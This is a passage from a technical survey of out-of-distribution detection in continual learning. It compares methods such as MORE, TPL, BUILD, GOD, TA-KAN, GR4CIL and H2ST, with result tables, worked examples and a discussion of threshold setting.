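| DER++ | 84.0% | 86.0% | 53.7% |
| HAT | 84.0% | 77.7% | 41.1% |
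| HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| SupSup | 87.9% | 79.2% | 44.6% |
| SupSup with CSI | 93.0% | 86.8% | 65.1% |

The final prediction is correct only if the head for the image's task classifies the image correctly and gives the highest output. Dividing the last column by the first therefore shows how often the system chose the right task for images that this head could classify. This rate rose from 49% for HAT to 69% with CSI, so better task identification accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

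Per-task AUROC is a poor way to compare different learners. Before any changes to its outputs, LwF had the highest AUROC, 88.3%, but a final accuracy of only 45.3%. ODIN lowered its AUROC to 87.1% and raised its accuracy to 51.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute this exception to LwF's strong recency bias. AUROC does not measure this bias, because adding the same amount to all of one task's scores leaves their ranking unchanged. The theorems account for it because they use probabilities rather than rankings.

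A small buffer can help correct differences in scale. Kim and colleagues used one to fit a scaling factor and a shift for each head's outputs. With HAT and CSI, this raised final accuracy from 63.3% to 65.2% with 10 tasks and from 54.6% to 58.0% with 20.

### Replaying old data as OOD examples

Later methods used pre-trained networks. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) left the CSI combinations out of their main comparison because CSI's contrastive training and altered images worked poorly with such networks.

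MORE, from 2022, obtains its unfamiliar examples from a replay buffer instead. It freezes a pre-trained transformer and inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, which hard attention masks protect. Each head has one extra output for images from outside its task. The method works in three steps:

1. Train the adapters and a new head on the new task's data, together with buffered images of earlier tasks. The correct answer for the buffered images is the extra output.
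2. Update the older heads in the same way, with images from later tasks as unfamiliar examples. Without this "back-update", the first head would never train on anything outside its own classes.
3. At test time, weight each head's class probabilities by a coefficient based on Mahalanobis distance, and choose the highest result across all heads.

ROW, the method Kim and colleagues proposed with their learnability result, gives each task one head for classifying its classes and another for out-of-distribution detection. Both heads use the same features, and ROW uses the buffer to fine-tune the detection head.

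Gupta and colleagues later tested MORE with and without the back-update in their experiments on buffer-free learning. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, final accuracy was 70.4% with the back-update and 71.7% without it. On CIFAR-10, the back-update raised accuracy from 86.1% to 90.2%. They conclude that the extra training may be unnecessary, though the CIFAR-10 result supports this less well.

### Comparing a task with the rest

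A detector normally measures how well an input fits one task. Lin and colleagues argue that a continual learner can do better because it also has some data from the other tasks. Suppose one task's inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the inputs of all other tasks follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.01. An input at 0 fits the first task better than an input at 1. But the other tasks' density is ten times the first task's at 0 and practically zero at 1. The input at 0 therefore probably belongs to another task, and the input at 1 almost certainly belongs to the first.

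The ratio of the two densities accounts for this. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test based on the same two distributions detects more inputs from other tasks at a given false-alarm rate. Lin and colleagues also proved that the ratio gives the highest possible AUROC for separating a task from the rest.

Their method, TPL, approximates the logarithm of the ratio:

$$S_k(x) = \alpha\,S_{\text{MD}}(x) + d_{\text{kNN}}(x)$$

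The first term is high when the input is close to the task's class means in Mahalanobis distance. The second is the distance to the nearest buffered images of other tasks. TPL combines this score with the head's largest logit so that the result is high if either one is high. It then applies a softmax across the combined scores of all tasks and multiplies each task's probability by the class probabilities within that task.

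TPL also uses adapters with hard attention masks. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over five sequences from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. DER, which is unrelated to DER++, expands the network with each task.

| Method | Pre-trained network | With half the buffer | Without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 66.1% | 63.6% | 45.6% |
| DER | 69.8% | 68.3% | 54.2% |
| MORE | 71.6% | 71.4% | 51.2% |
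| ROW | 73.7% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| TPL | 76.2% | 75.6% | 57.5% |

Jointly training the pre-trained network on all classes reached 81.3%, so TPL closed about half of the gap between MORE and joint training. MORE and ROW beat DER only with pre-training, which suggests that part of their advantage came from the frozen features. Both of TPL's scores helped. HAT alone averaged 63.4%, adding the density ratio raised the average to 71.3%, and adding the largest logit raised it to 76.2%.

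### Working without a buffer

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the heads need a replay buffer. Their system, BUILD, has the same transformer, adapters and masks as MORE, but trains each head only on its own task. It detects out-of-distribution inputs entirely at test time, using output-based scores alone or combined with Mahalanobis distance. BUILD still stores class means and covariances, which remain valid because of the masks.

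The results below are for CIFAR-100. Accuracy is for learned classes, while AUROC measures how well the whole system separates them from unseen classes in later tasks.

| System and score | 10 tasks: final accuracy | 10 tasks: AUROC | 20 tasks: final accuracy | 20 tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE, softmax and Mahalanobis | 70.4% | 81.1% | 69.9% | 80.0% |
| BUILD, energy and Mahalanobis | 73.5% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 78.4% |
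| MORE, energy alone | 4.7% | 65.8% | 1.6% | 61.4% |
| BUILD, energy alone | 69.4% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 75.3% |

With a suitable score, BUILD matched MORE on sequences of 10 tasks and did slightly worse on sequences of 20. It trained in about half the time and used a third of MORE's memory on CIFAR-10 and half on CIFAR-100. A buffer may therefore still help in long sequences, but most of the performance does not depend on it.

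BUILD was also much less sensitive to the choice of score. MORE's accuracy probably collapses with energy because its heads differ in scale. Softmax probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but energy is unbounded, and the back-update trains older heads differently from the newest one. Without the back-update, MORE's final accuracy with energy on ten tasks was 38.3%.

### Fixing the positions of the classes

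The heads can also use a common geometry from the start. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-driven OOD Detectors Are Class-Incremental Learners*, replace each head's learned weights with fixed directions in feature space, called anchors. The anchors are spread as widely as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two anchors for a task with $C$ classes. Three anchors are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96.

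Training uses one loss to move an image's features closer to its own class's anchor than to the others, and a second, ArcFace, to enforce an extra margin between them, which makes each class more compact. The score is the cosine between an image's features and an anchor, so all heads use the same scale from −1 to 1. The method, called GOD, stores no old images.

GOD's backbone is a frozen transformer with 12 blocks. Small matrices that modify the first nine blocks are trained on the first task and then stay fixed for all later tasks. Only the last three blocks have separate matrices for each task. To avoid running every task's version on every image, GOD first makes a rough prediction with a running average of these task-specific matrices. It then recomputes the features using only the matrices for the tasks that contain the three most likely classes.

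With ten tasks, this version of GOD had the highest average incremental accuracy among the compared methods that store no old images:

| Dataset | GOD | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.5% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.1% | 73.1% |

The lead was small on CIFAR-100 and larger on Stanford Cars, whose classes are similar-looking car models. All methods used one class order and one random seed, so leads of less than a point may be due to chance. The figures are also not comparable with TPL's, because Lin and colleagues used a network whose pre-training left out 389 ImageNet classes similar to those in the tests. When they used a network pre-trained on all of ImageNet, TPL's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks rose from 76.5% to 82.4%.

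Jia and colleagues support the design with a theorem that sets an upper limit on the gap between a head's average score for its own task and its average score for other tasks. The limit rises when classes lie farther apart and are more compact. A higher limit allows a larger gap but does not guarantee one, so the experiments are the stronger evidence. In one experiment, they trained a model on two tasks in turn and compared the confidence of the right head with that of the wrong one. The wrong head was often more confident with ordinary heads, but this happened far less with GOD.

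### Inputs that belong to no task

An input from an unseen class has no correct task, so a score that is ideal for choosing between tasks can mislead. Suppose the inputs of one task are normally distributed around 0 and the inputs of all other tasks around 10, both with variance 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second is 50 at 0, a typical input for the first task, and 250 at −20, which is far from everything the system has learned. The ratio correctly indicates that the first task is the better match, but not that both matches are poor. TPL's task probabilities have the same limitation because they always add up to one over the learned tasks.

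Kim and colleagues extended their theory by adding "none of these" as another possible task. Its probability depends on how strongly all the detectors reject the input:

$$P(\text{none} \mid x) = \frac{\prod_i (1 - q_i(x))}{\sum_i q_i(x) + \prod_i (1 - q_i(x))}$$

For this extended problem, the detectors must reject unseen classes as well as those of other tasks. If each detector independently accepts an image from an unseen class with probability 0.05, the probability that they all reject it is 0.86 with three tasks but only 0.36 with 20. The probability falls because more detectors can accept the image by mistake, even though each detector's error rate is unchanged.

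The same thing happens when each head makes a yes-or-no decision and the system flags an image only if all heads reject it. If each head wrongly accepts 5% of unknown images, independently of the others, 20 heads together accept

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

To keep the share of unknown images accepted by at least one of 20 heads at 5%, each head could accept only 0.26% of them. Adding heads also reduces false alarms. If every head accepts 95% of its own images and 5% of all others, the share of known images that the system flags as unknown falls from 5% with one head to 1.9% with 20. But only wrong heads accept the images that are no longer flagged, so the system misclassifies them.

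In practice, the heads' errors are not independent. If 20 heads each accept 5% of unknown images, the share accepted by at least one head can range from 5%, when they all accept the same images, to 100%, when no two accept the same image. Sharing a pre-trained network makes the errors overlap, because an image with unusually strong features can raise the scores of many heads at once. Specialisation reduces the overlap, because a jackal is most likely to be accepted by the head that learned foxes, and an unfamiliar truck by the head that learned cars. Training heads to reject each other's classes, as MORE does, may reduce it further.

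Gupta and colleagues' results are consistent with some accumulation of errors. When they split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks instead of 10, the AUROC on unseen classes fell by 1.1 points for MORE and 2.7 for BUILD, using the better score for each method. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of heads, because each head also learned half as many classes.

Their results also show that choosing the right task and rejecting unseen classes can improve or fail separately. The model chooses the task whose head gives the highest score, and uses the size of that score to decide whether to reject the input. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, adding Mahalanobis distance to BUILD's softmax score raised final accuracy from 62.9% to 71.5%, while AUROC on unseen classes rose only from 79.3% to 79.5%. On CIFAR-10, replacing MORE's softmax score with energy cut final accuracy from 89.0% to 43.0%,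 but AUROC fell only from 89.9% to 80.2%.

The main experiments on TPL and GOD measure only accuracy on learned classes, so they do not test rejection of unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC figures for HAT with CSI are computed with other learned tasks counted as unfamiliar. *Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse* (2026) evaluates both continual learning and continual OOD detection. Its method creates compact, well-separated classes in a frozen network.

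## Detection on frozen pre-trained networks

A continual learner can start from a network already trained on a large collection of images and leave its weights unchanged. For each task, it then trains only a few small added parts. These include the head, so recency bias remains a problem.

### How prompts adapt a frozen network

The frozen network is usually a vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes all the vectors together. A prompt is a short sequence of extra vectors that the system adds to this input. Training adjusts the prompt, which changes the features the network computes while its weights stay the same.

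Each task has its own prompts, and each prompt has a key, a vector that describes the images it suits. A typical system handles a test image in four steps:

1. Run the image through the frozen network without prompts. The resulting feature vector is the query $q(x)$.
2. Compute the cosine similarity $\gamma(q(x), k)$ between the query and every key $k$.
3. Add the prompts with the most similar keys to the input. Some methods mix all the prompts instead, weighted by similarity.
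4. Run the image through the network again with these prompts, and pass the features to a single head that covers all classes.

During training, an additional loss pulls the current task's keys towards the queries of that task's images. The system needs no task label at test time because it uses the keys to select prompts. An image's query never changes, so an old key stays valid as long as later training doesn't change it.

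Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Prompt Knowledge Transfer for Open-World Continual Learning*, tested their learner without this protection by removing the prompts and fine-tuning the whole pre-trained network on each task. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, final accuracy fell from 84.1% to 40.5%. The version with prompts stored no old images and came within about two points of the 86.1% reached by training on all tasks together.

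Frozen features can also be good enough for detection. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), a detector on a frozen DINOv3 network separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 94.3%, without using class labels. However, the test did not use a sequence of tasks, and the pre-training data may have included the classes treated as unknown.

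Freezing the network also removes the need to recompute stored reference data after each task. *MAND* (Im, Lim and Kim, 2026) must recompute this data because its network, which recognises activities from video and motion sensors, keeps changing.

A prompt-based learner can still change in two ways. The features of an image from an earlier task can change if a later task adds a prompt whose key matches the image better than the keys from its own task. The head also keeps training, and without a buffer it trains only on new classes.

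### An early prompt-based detector

Pro-KT, by Li and colleagues, keeps the prompts and keys of all tasks in a bank and uses the largest logit as the familiarity score. After each task, it stores a threshold equal to a constant times the average score of the training images. If a test image comes with a task label, Pro-KT applies that task's threshold. Otherwise, it applies the latest one.

With the next task's classes as OOD inputs, the reported AUROC on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks was 92.7% with task labels and 91.0% without them. Task labels made a larger difference on a sequence of five different datasets, where AUROC was 88.6% with them and 82.8% without. Seven standard detectors scored between 49.6% and 52.6% on CIFAR-100, about the same as guessing.

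These may not be ordinary AUROC figures. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, yet Pro-KT's reported value dropped to 50.0% when Li and colleagues removed its thresholds. The calculation may have used the final decisions instead of the scores. Udayangani and colleagues later re-ran Pro-KT with a stronger head and obtained 83.6% on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. In the same comparison, MSP on an ordinary prompt-based learner reached 89.3%, so Pro-KT's large advantage over simple scores did not reappear.

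### A head with local responses

Udayangani and colleagues address recency bias in the head. Their method, TA-KAN, builds on a head that an earlier study introduced to reduce forgetting. It uses an idea from Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a separate function for each input value instead of a single weight.

In a linear head, changing the weight of a feature changes its contribution to the logit at every value of that feature. The new head first passes each feature through a row of bell-shaped curves, called radial basis functions (RBFs), with centres $a_i$ spaced evenly at a distance $s$:

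$$\phi_i(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{(z - a_i)^2}{2(\alpha s)^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the value of one feature, and $\alpha$ sets the width of the curves. The standard head uses $\alpha = 1$. Each class has a separate weight for every curve of every feature, and its logit is the weighted sum of the curves' values. If the images of a new class have values near 0.8 for some feature, training mainly changes the weights of curves centred near 0.8, so an old class that depends on values near 0.2 is largely unaffected.

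On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the RBF head raised final accuracy from 73.9% to 81.6% with five tasks and from 61.7% to 75.2% with twenty. The RBF head has more weights than a linear head, but that alone does not explain the gain, because a conventional head with two or more layers and the same number of weights did worse than the linear one.

The RBF head improved detection less than classification and still had a strong recency bias, which led Udayangani and colleagues to change the widths.

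### Narrower curves for earlier tasks

A narrower curve is more sensitive to small differences. When a feature lies half a step from a curve's centre, the response is 0.88 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.61 with $\alpha = 0.5$. An unfamiliar image whose features differ slightly from those of a known class therefore loses more of its response with narrow curves, but so do unusual members of the known class.

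TA-KAN gives the earliest task the narrowest curves and widens them in equal steps. With $N$ tasks, the width factor of task $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \frac{t-1}{N-1}\,(1 - \alpha_{\min})$$

With five tasks and $\alpha_{\min} = 0.5$, the factors are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. All tasks share the same head weights, so the method adds no parameters to the RBF head. During training, the current task is known, and the system uses that task's width. At test time, it finds the key most similar to the query and uses the width of that key's task. An unfamiliar image therefore gets the width of the known task it most resembles. If the most similar key belongs to the wrong task, a known image passes through curves of a different width from those used to train its class.

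The formula depends on a task's position in the sequence, not on its current age. The first task's curves are narrow even while it is the newest task, and their width never changes. The formula also requires the total number of tasks in advance. Udayangani and colleagues suggest giving any additional tasks a factor of 1, but those tasks would all have the same width, so the method could not counter a bias among them.

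### Multiplying confidence by key similarity

The second change is to the familiarity score. TA-KAN multiplies the largest class probability by the similarity to the nearest key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$S(x) = \max_c p_c(x) \cdot \frac{1 + \max_k \gamma(q(x), k)}{2}$$

Suppose the head gives an unknown image a probability of 0.90 and an old-class image 0.70. If their similarities to the nearest key are 0.2 and 0.8, their scores are 0.54 and 0.63, so the old-class image correctly ranks higher.

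The keys act as stored statistics of whole tasks and are far fewer than the training images. Udayangani and colleagues compared them with detectors that had a buffer of 1,000 images. On CUB-200, distance to the nearest buffered images gave an AUROC of 57.2%. NNGuide, which combines such distances with the head's confidence, reached 86.0%, and the key-guided score reached 86.2%. The gap in FPR95 was wider, with 55.2% for NNGuide and 50.3% for the key-guided score.

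### How much detection improves

Before each new task, Udayangani and colleagues treat the test images of all learned classes as ID and those of the next task as OOD. A sequence of $N$ tasks therefore allows $N-1$ evaluations. They say they measured their main results after the last task, but do not explain how they did so when no next task remained to supply OOD images. The results most likely come from the model after $N-1$ tasks, which they also used to analyze recency bias.

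On this reading, the five-task version of CUB-200 has 160 known species and 40 unknown ones, and the 20-task version has 190 and 10. The columns below therefore differ in the split between known and unknown species as well as in the number of tasks. Each cell has the FPR95 followed by the AUROC, in percent.

| Head and score | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, MSP | 66.2 / 79.3 | 71.9 / 77.4 | 67.9 / 79.6 |
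| RBF, MSP | 59.7 / 83.5 | 71.1 / 80.5 | 59.7 / 81.9 |
| RBF, He and Zhu's bias correction | 58.0 / 84.6 | 67.9 / 80.7 | 60.7 / 80.2 |
| RBF, MaxLogit | 54.2 / 85.4 | 57.0 / 82.7 | 59.7 / 80.7 |
| TA-KAN, MSP | 52.1 / 85.9 | 70.6 / 81.6 | 51.4 / 84.4 |
| TA-KAN, key-guided score | 48.7 / 86.4 | 68.3 / 82.0 | 50.5 / 84.8 |

The full method lowered FPR95 by 10.9 points with five tasks and by 9.2 points with 20, compared with MSP on the standard RBF head. Accuracy changed little, falling 0.7 points with five tasks and rising 0.5 points with 20.

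With ten tasks, the method gained much less. He and Zhu's older bias correction had a slightly lower FPR95. MaxLogit on the standard RBF head did better on both measures, with an FPR95 more than 11 points lower. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit, which requires no training, helped more here than the new widths and keys together.

The advantage is also small on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. With 5 to 20 tasks, the full method's AUROC was less than half a point above that of the older bias correction, though with 40 tasks the lead grew to 1.6 points. The energy score on the standard RBF head did better than both:

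| Score on ImageNet-R (AUROC) | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, MSP | 84.8% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| RBF, He and Zhu's bias correction | 85.5% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| RBF, energy | 87.5% | 87.7% | 86.9% |
| TA-KAN, key-guided score | 85.9% | 86.9% | 86.1% |

The results in this table are averages over three class orders. For the RBF head with MSP and 20 tasks, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for AUROC and 7.8 for FPR95, so small differences are weak evidence even though all methods used the same orders.

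The two changes also helped DualPrompt, another prompt-based learner, lowering its FPR95 from 71.8% to 62.8% on CUB-200 with ten tasks. Adding the keys to the new widths improved FPR95 by 4.3 points but lowered AUROC by 1.2 points.

### When narrow curves help

To find out which parts matter, Udayangani and colleagues tested several versions on CUB-200. The table shows averages over the three sequence lengths. The score is MSP except where the table mentions keys.

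| Version | FPR95 | AUROC | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 68.7% | 78.8% | 68.0% |
| RBF, standard width | 63.5% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| RBF, narrow curves for all tasks | 60.1% | 82.3% | 76.1% |
| RBF, learned width for each task | 64.7% | 81.5% | 78.2% |
| RBF, standard width, with keys | 58.5% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| TA-KAN widths, without keys | 58.0% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| TA-KAN widths, with keys | 55.8% | 84.4% | 78.0% |

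Each change alone lowered FPR95 by five points or slightly more, but together they lowered it by only 7.7 points, so they partly correct the same errors. The keys helped even though every unknown image also showed a bird. Letting the network learn its own widths made detection slightly worse. Udayangani and colleagues suggest that the learned curves fit the known tasks too closely.

Narrowing all the curves equally lowered FPR95 by 3.4 points and accuracy by 2.3 points. TA-KAN's varied widths did better on both measures at the end of the sequence. Averaged over all steps, however, the equally narrow curves had a slightly lower FPR95 (54.3% vs. 55.2%) and a slightly higher AUROC (85.8% vs. 85.6%). The evidence for giving each task a different width therefore comes from the end of the sequence, when the model has had the most training since learning the oldest classes. With keys, TA-KAN also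 did best on average over all steps.

In the five-task sequence, narrowing the curves further by lowering $\alpha_{\min}$ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 78.4% and did not further improve detection with keys.

Udayangani and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much the members of a class vary. Two bird species may differ only in small details, so a head that reacts to small differences can separate an unknown species from a known one. In ImageNet-R, the same class may appear as a cartoon, a sketch and an origami figure. Narrow curves can then cause the head to flag an unusual member of a class as unfamiliar.

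This explanation fits the larger gains on CUB-200, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and the weak result with ten tasks on CUB-200 needs a different one. A more direct test would vary the range of styles within the same classes and measure how the best width changes.

A head that classifies more accurately can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. With 20 tasks on CUB-200, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest stored class average had a final accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 75.7% for TA-KAN, but its FPR95, where lower is better, was 76.4%, compared with 50.5%.

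### Choosing a task with image and text features

CLIP is a pre-trained pair of networks, one for images and one for text. It classifies an image by comparing the image's features with the text features of each class name. *GR4CIL* (Wang and Guo, 2026) freezes CLIP's weights and adds small trainable matrices. Each task has its own matrices in the image network, which are frozen when the task ends, while all tasks share one set in the text network.

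Sharing is less risky for text because class names take almost no space to store. During each new task, one loss keeps the text features of old class names close to saved copies, and another keeps the features of new class names from getting too close to those of other names. After training, the average cosine similarity between the old text features and their copies was above 0.99 on all three datasets that Wang and Guo examined.

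The separate image matrices again make scores hard to compare across tasks. CLIP's image and text features lie in different regions of the feature space, and training widens the gap between them by a different amount for each task. If one task has a small gap, images from other tasks may score high on its class names.

GR4CIL addresses this with a small extra classifier for each task, which may only use directions in feature space that the task's text features leave unused. If $v_t$ is the image's feature vector computed with task $t$'s matrices, the score for a class $c$ in that task is

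$$q_c(x) = \langle v_t, u_c \rangle + 0.2\,g_c(v_t) + 0.2\,\langle v_t, \mu_c \rangle$$

Here $u_c$ is the text feature vector of the class name, $g_c$ is the extra classifier's output, and $\mu_c$ is the average image feature vector of the class. The system predicts the class with the highest score across all tasks, and this also determines which task it chooses. In one run on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the system chose the right task for 83.7% of images and the right class for 83.2%, so nearly all its errors came from choosing the wrong task.

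Wang and Guo used the largest class probability to detect OOD inputs and treated all classes from later tasks as OOD. The table shows the final accuracy and the average AUROC over the stages of the same CIFAR-100 sequence as they added each part of the method.

| Version | Average AUROC | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate image matrices, shared text matrices | 86.5% | 79.4% |
| With the two text losses | 88.3% | 80.9% |
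| With the extra classifier | 88.9% | 82.9% |
| With class averages (full method) | 89.1% | 83.2% |

The text losses account for most of the improvement in detection, and the extra classifier accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. AdapterVLM, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, had an average AUROC of 88.6%, while Continual-CLIP, which uses CLIP without further training, had 78.4%. Training on the known classes therefore helped detection considerably, but GR4CIL led AdapterVLM by only half a point.

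GR4CIL computes an image's features once for every task, whereas a prompt-based learner such as TA-KAN needs the same number of passes however many tasks there are. On CUB-200 with five tasks, TA-KAN took 4.59 milliseconds per image, compared with 4.57 for the linear head.

Wang and Guo also propose a rule for acting on unfamiliar images. For each task, the system computes probabilities over that task's classes and compares the largest with the task's threshold. If it rejects the image for every task, it can fall back on CLIP's original ability to match images to arbitrary class names. The AUROC figures do not measure how often this rule is correct, and Wang and Guo list its dependence on the thresholds as a limitation.

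## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one to decide whether to flag each input. The usual method is to score known inputs that the network has not trained on and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of them. With 1,000 such inputs, the threshold is the 51st lowest score. This method needs no examples of OOD inputs, but it works only if the held-out inputs resemble the known inputs that the detector will receive.

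### Why thresholds go out of date

A continual learner may no longer have held-out data from old tasks. Udayangani and colleagues include this limit in their problem definition, which allows the detector to use only the latest task's training data before each new task. A threshold based on those data suits recent classes but can be too high for old ones, because recency bias lowers their scores. Using training data instead of held-out data can also set the threshold too high, because networks tend to score images they have trained on higher than new images of the same classes.

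Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and means of 10 for the latest classes, 8 for old classes and 5 for unknown inputs. A threshold of 6.7 accepts 95% of inputs from the latest classes but flags 26% of inputs from old classes. Lowering it to 4.7 would accept 95% of old-class inputs but raise the share of unknown inputs accepted from 20% to 56%.

Scores also move as the head grows. Energy rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, when 10 equal logits become 100, but it changes much less when one logit dominates, as these invented examples show:

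| Input | Score | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown image, every logit 3 | Energy | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Known image, one logit 8 and the rest 0 | Energy | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Known image, one logit 4 and the rest 0 | MSP | 0.86 | 0.36 |

An energy threshold of 7 flags the unknown image when there are 10 classes but accepts it when there are 100, so an old energy threshold tends to miss more unknown inputs over time. AUROC would not reveal this problem because the known image still scores higher. An MSP threshold of 0.7 accepts the last image at first but later flags it, so an old MSP threshold tends to cause more false alarms over time.

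ElAraby and colleagues focus on class-incremental learning partly for this reason, since the head does not grow in domain-incremental learning.

### One threshold or one per task

A system can keep one threshold throughout, reset it after each task, or store a separate one for every task.

| Approach | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | Held-out data from the first task | Scores move as the network learns |
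| Reset on the latest task | Held-out data from that task | Too many false alarms on old classes |
| Reset on all tasks | Held-out data from every task | False alarms still differ between tasks |
| One per task | Held-out data from each task, and a way to identify an input's task | Fails when the system chooses the wrong task |

Resetting the threshold on data from all tasks comes closest to the benchmark procedure, since FPR95 uses a threshold computed from the known test inputs. In the example above, with nine old tasks and one new task of equal size, this threshold would be about 4.8. It would flag 5.5% of old-class inputs and 0.5% of new-class inputs, and accept 54% of unknown inputs. A system without old data can't set this threshold, so its actual error rates may differ greatly from the published FPR95.

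Separate thresholds let the system require higher scores for classes that usually receive them. This helps because recency bias often leads the network to assign unknown images to new classes. However, stored thresholds become outdated if later training changes the scores of old classes, and recomputing them from a buffer gives only rough values. With 200 held-out images per task, the false-alarm rate would typically differ from its 5% target by about 1.5 percentage points, even if those images were representative.

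Another option is to tune each threshold on artificial unknown examples. *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* (2025) sets each task's threshold to the average score of that task's training data multiplied by a factor $r$. To find $r$, it adds artificial known and unknown examples to the task's test set and runs a ternary search, which repeatedly compares two values within a range and discards the third of the range beyond the worse one. Choosing a threshold on test data inflates later results on the same data, so a separate validation set would be safer.

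*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, uses the model's errors on validation data as a stand-in for OOD inputs and chooses the threshold that best separates them from correct predictions. In a continual learner, many errors come from forgotten classes, so a threshold chosen this way may detect mistakes well without being good at detecting new classes.

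### H2ST: a test in place of a threshold

*H2ST* (Liu, Zhao and Guo, 2025) replaces the score threshold with a series of two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. One way to do this is to train a classifier to tell the sets apart. If its accuracy is no better than guessing, the sets probably come from the same distribution.

H2ST keeps a small classifier and a buffer of stored examples for every learned task. When a new input arrives, it starts with the first task:

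1. Draw a random example from the task's buffer and compute the features of both the example and the new input with the current network.
2. Let the task's classifier predict which of the two is stored and which is new.
3. Train the classifier on this pair with the correct answers.
4. Take the classifier's accuracy over the last $w$ pairs, which is $2w$ predictions, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range of plausible values for its true accuracy.
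5. If the interval contains 50%, accept the input as belonging to this task and stop. Otherwise, repeat the steps with the next task.
6. If every task's test rejects the input, flag it as OOD.

With a window of 50 pairs and a significance level of 5%, 55 correct predictions out of 100 give an interval of 45% to 65%, so H2ST accepts the input. With 65 correct predictions, the interval is 55% to 74%, and H2ST moves on to the next task.

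H2ST replaces the threshold with a window and a significance level, which someone still has to choose but which don't depend on the scale of the logits. Feature drift also affects H2ST less than it affects stored means, because H2ST computes the features of stored examples with the current network. If known inputs come equally from $T$ tasks, stopping early requires an average of $(T+1)/2$ tests instead of $T$. With nine tasks, H2ST took 16.7 milliseconds per input, compared with 22.0 for a version that ran every test.

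Liu and colleagues compared H2ST with other detectors on seven image datasets. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with known inputs as the positive class. The table shows results with experience replay and 200 stored examples per task.

| Detector | F1, CIFAR-100 | F1, all datasets | Correct task, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 54.4% | 56.4% | 32.7% |
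| MORE | 56.1% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| H2ST | 84.2% | 86.5% | 88.1% |

Liu and colleagues tuned the other detectors' thresholds using the correct labels, which should have favoured those detectors. Even so, MaxLogit did barely better on CIFAR-100 than accepting every input, which would score an F1 of 52.9% given the numbers of known and unknown inputs in the test. H2ST's advantage also depends on how many examples the buffer stores. With 40 per task, its average F1 fell to 41.0%.

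The order of the inputs matters even more. H2ST evaluates a window of recent inputs, so one unusual input among many ordinary ones has little effect on the window's accuracy. In the main tests on CIFAR-100, each new task supplied 6,000 unknown inputs, compared with at most 4,000 known ones. When Liu and colleagues cut the unknown inputs to 2,000 and doubled the known ones, F1 averaged 52.9% across two replay methods. Accepting every input would have given an F1 of about 87% on that stream, so H2ST must have flagged a large share of the known inputs.

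An experiment in the supplement to *H2ST* (2025) shows how a test that compares distributions can fail. A single classifier compared incoming digits with stored examples from all learned tasks. After the second task, it flagged all 6,000 unknown digits but also 3,830 of the 4,000 known ones. The known digits came from one task at a time, so as a group they differed from the mixed set of stored examples. Using a separate test for each task avoids this, but the same error could occur within a task if the recent inputs all belong to one of its classes.

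Liu and colleagues designed H2ST for task-incremental learning. The test identifies an input's task, and the network then chooses among that task's classes. Different tasks may use the same labels, such as "normal" and "abnormal" for both lung X-rays and liver scans. The experiments do not cover a class-incremental learner with one head for all classes.

### How many flags are right

A threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs can produce mostly false alarms if unknown inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 known and 100 unknown inputs, and its FPR95 is 80%, meaning that it accepts 80% of unknown inputs at this threshold. It flags 500 known inputs (5%) and 20 unknown ones (20%), so only 20 of its 520 flags are correct.

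| FPR95 | Unknown inputs flagged | All flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 520 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 50 | 550 | 9.1% |
| 0% | 100 | 600 | 16.7% |

An input chosen at random has a 1% chance of being unknown, so even the first detector helps an analyst who has time to check 520 inputs. But even a detector that catches every unknown input produces five false alarms for each correct flag, because the threshold allows 500 false alarms. Reducing false alarms requires a lower threshold, at which the detector misses more unknown inputs.

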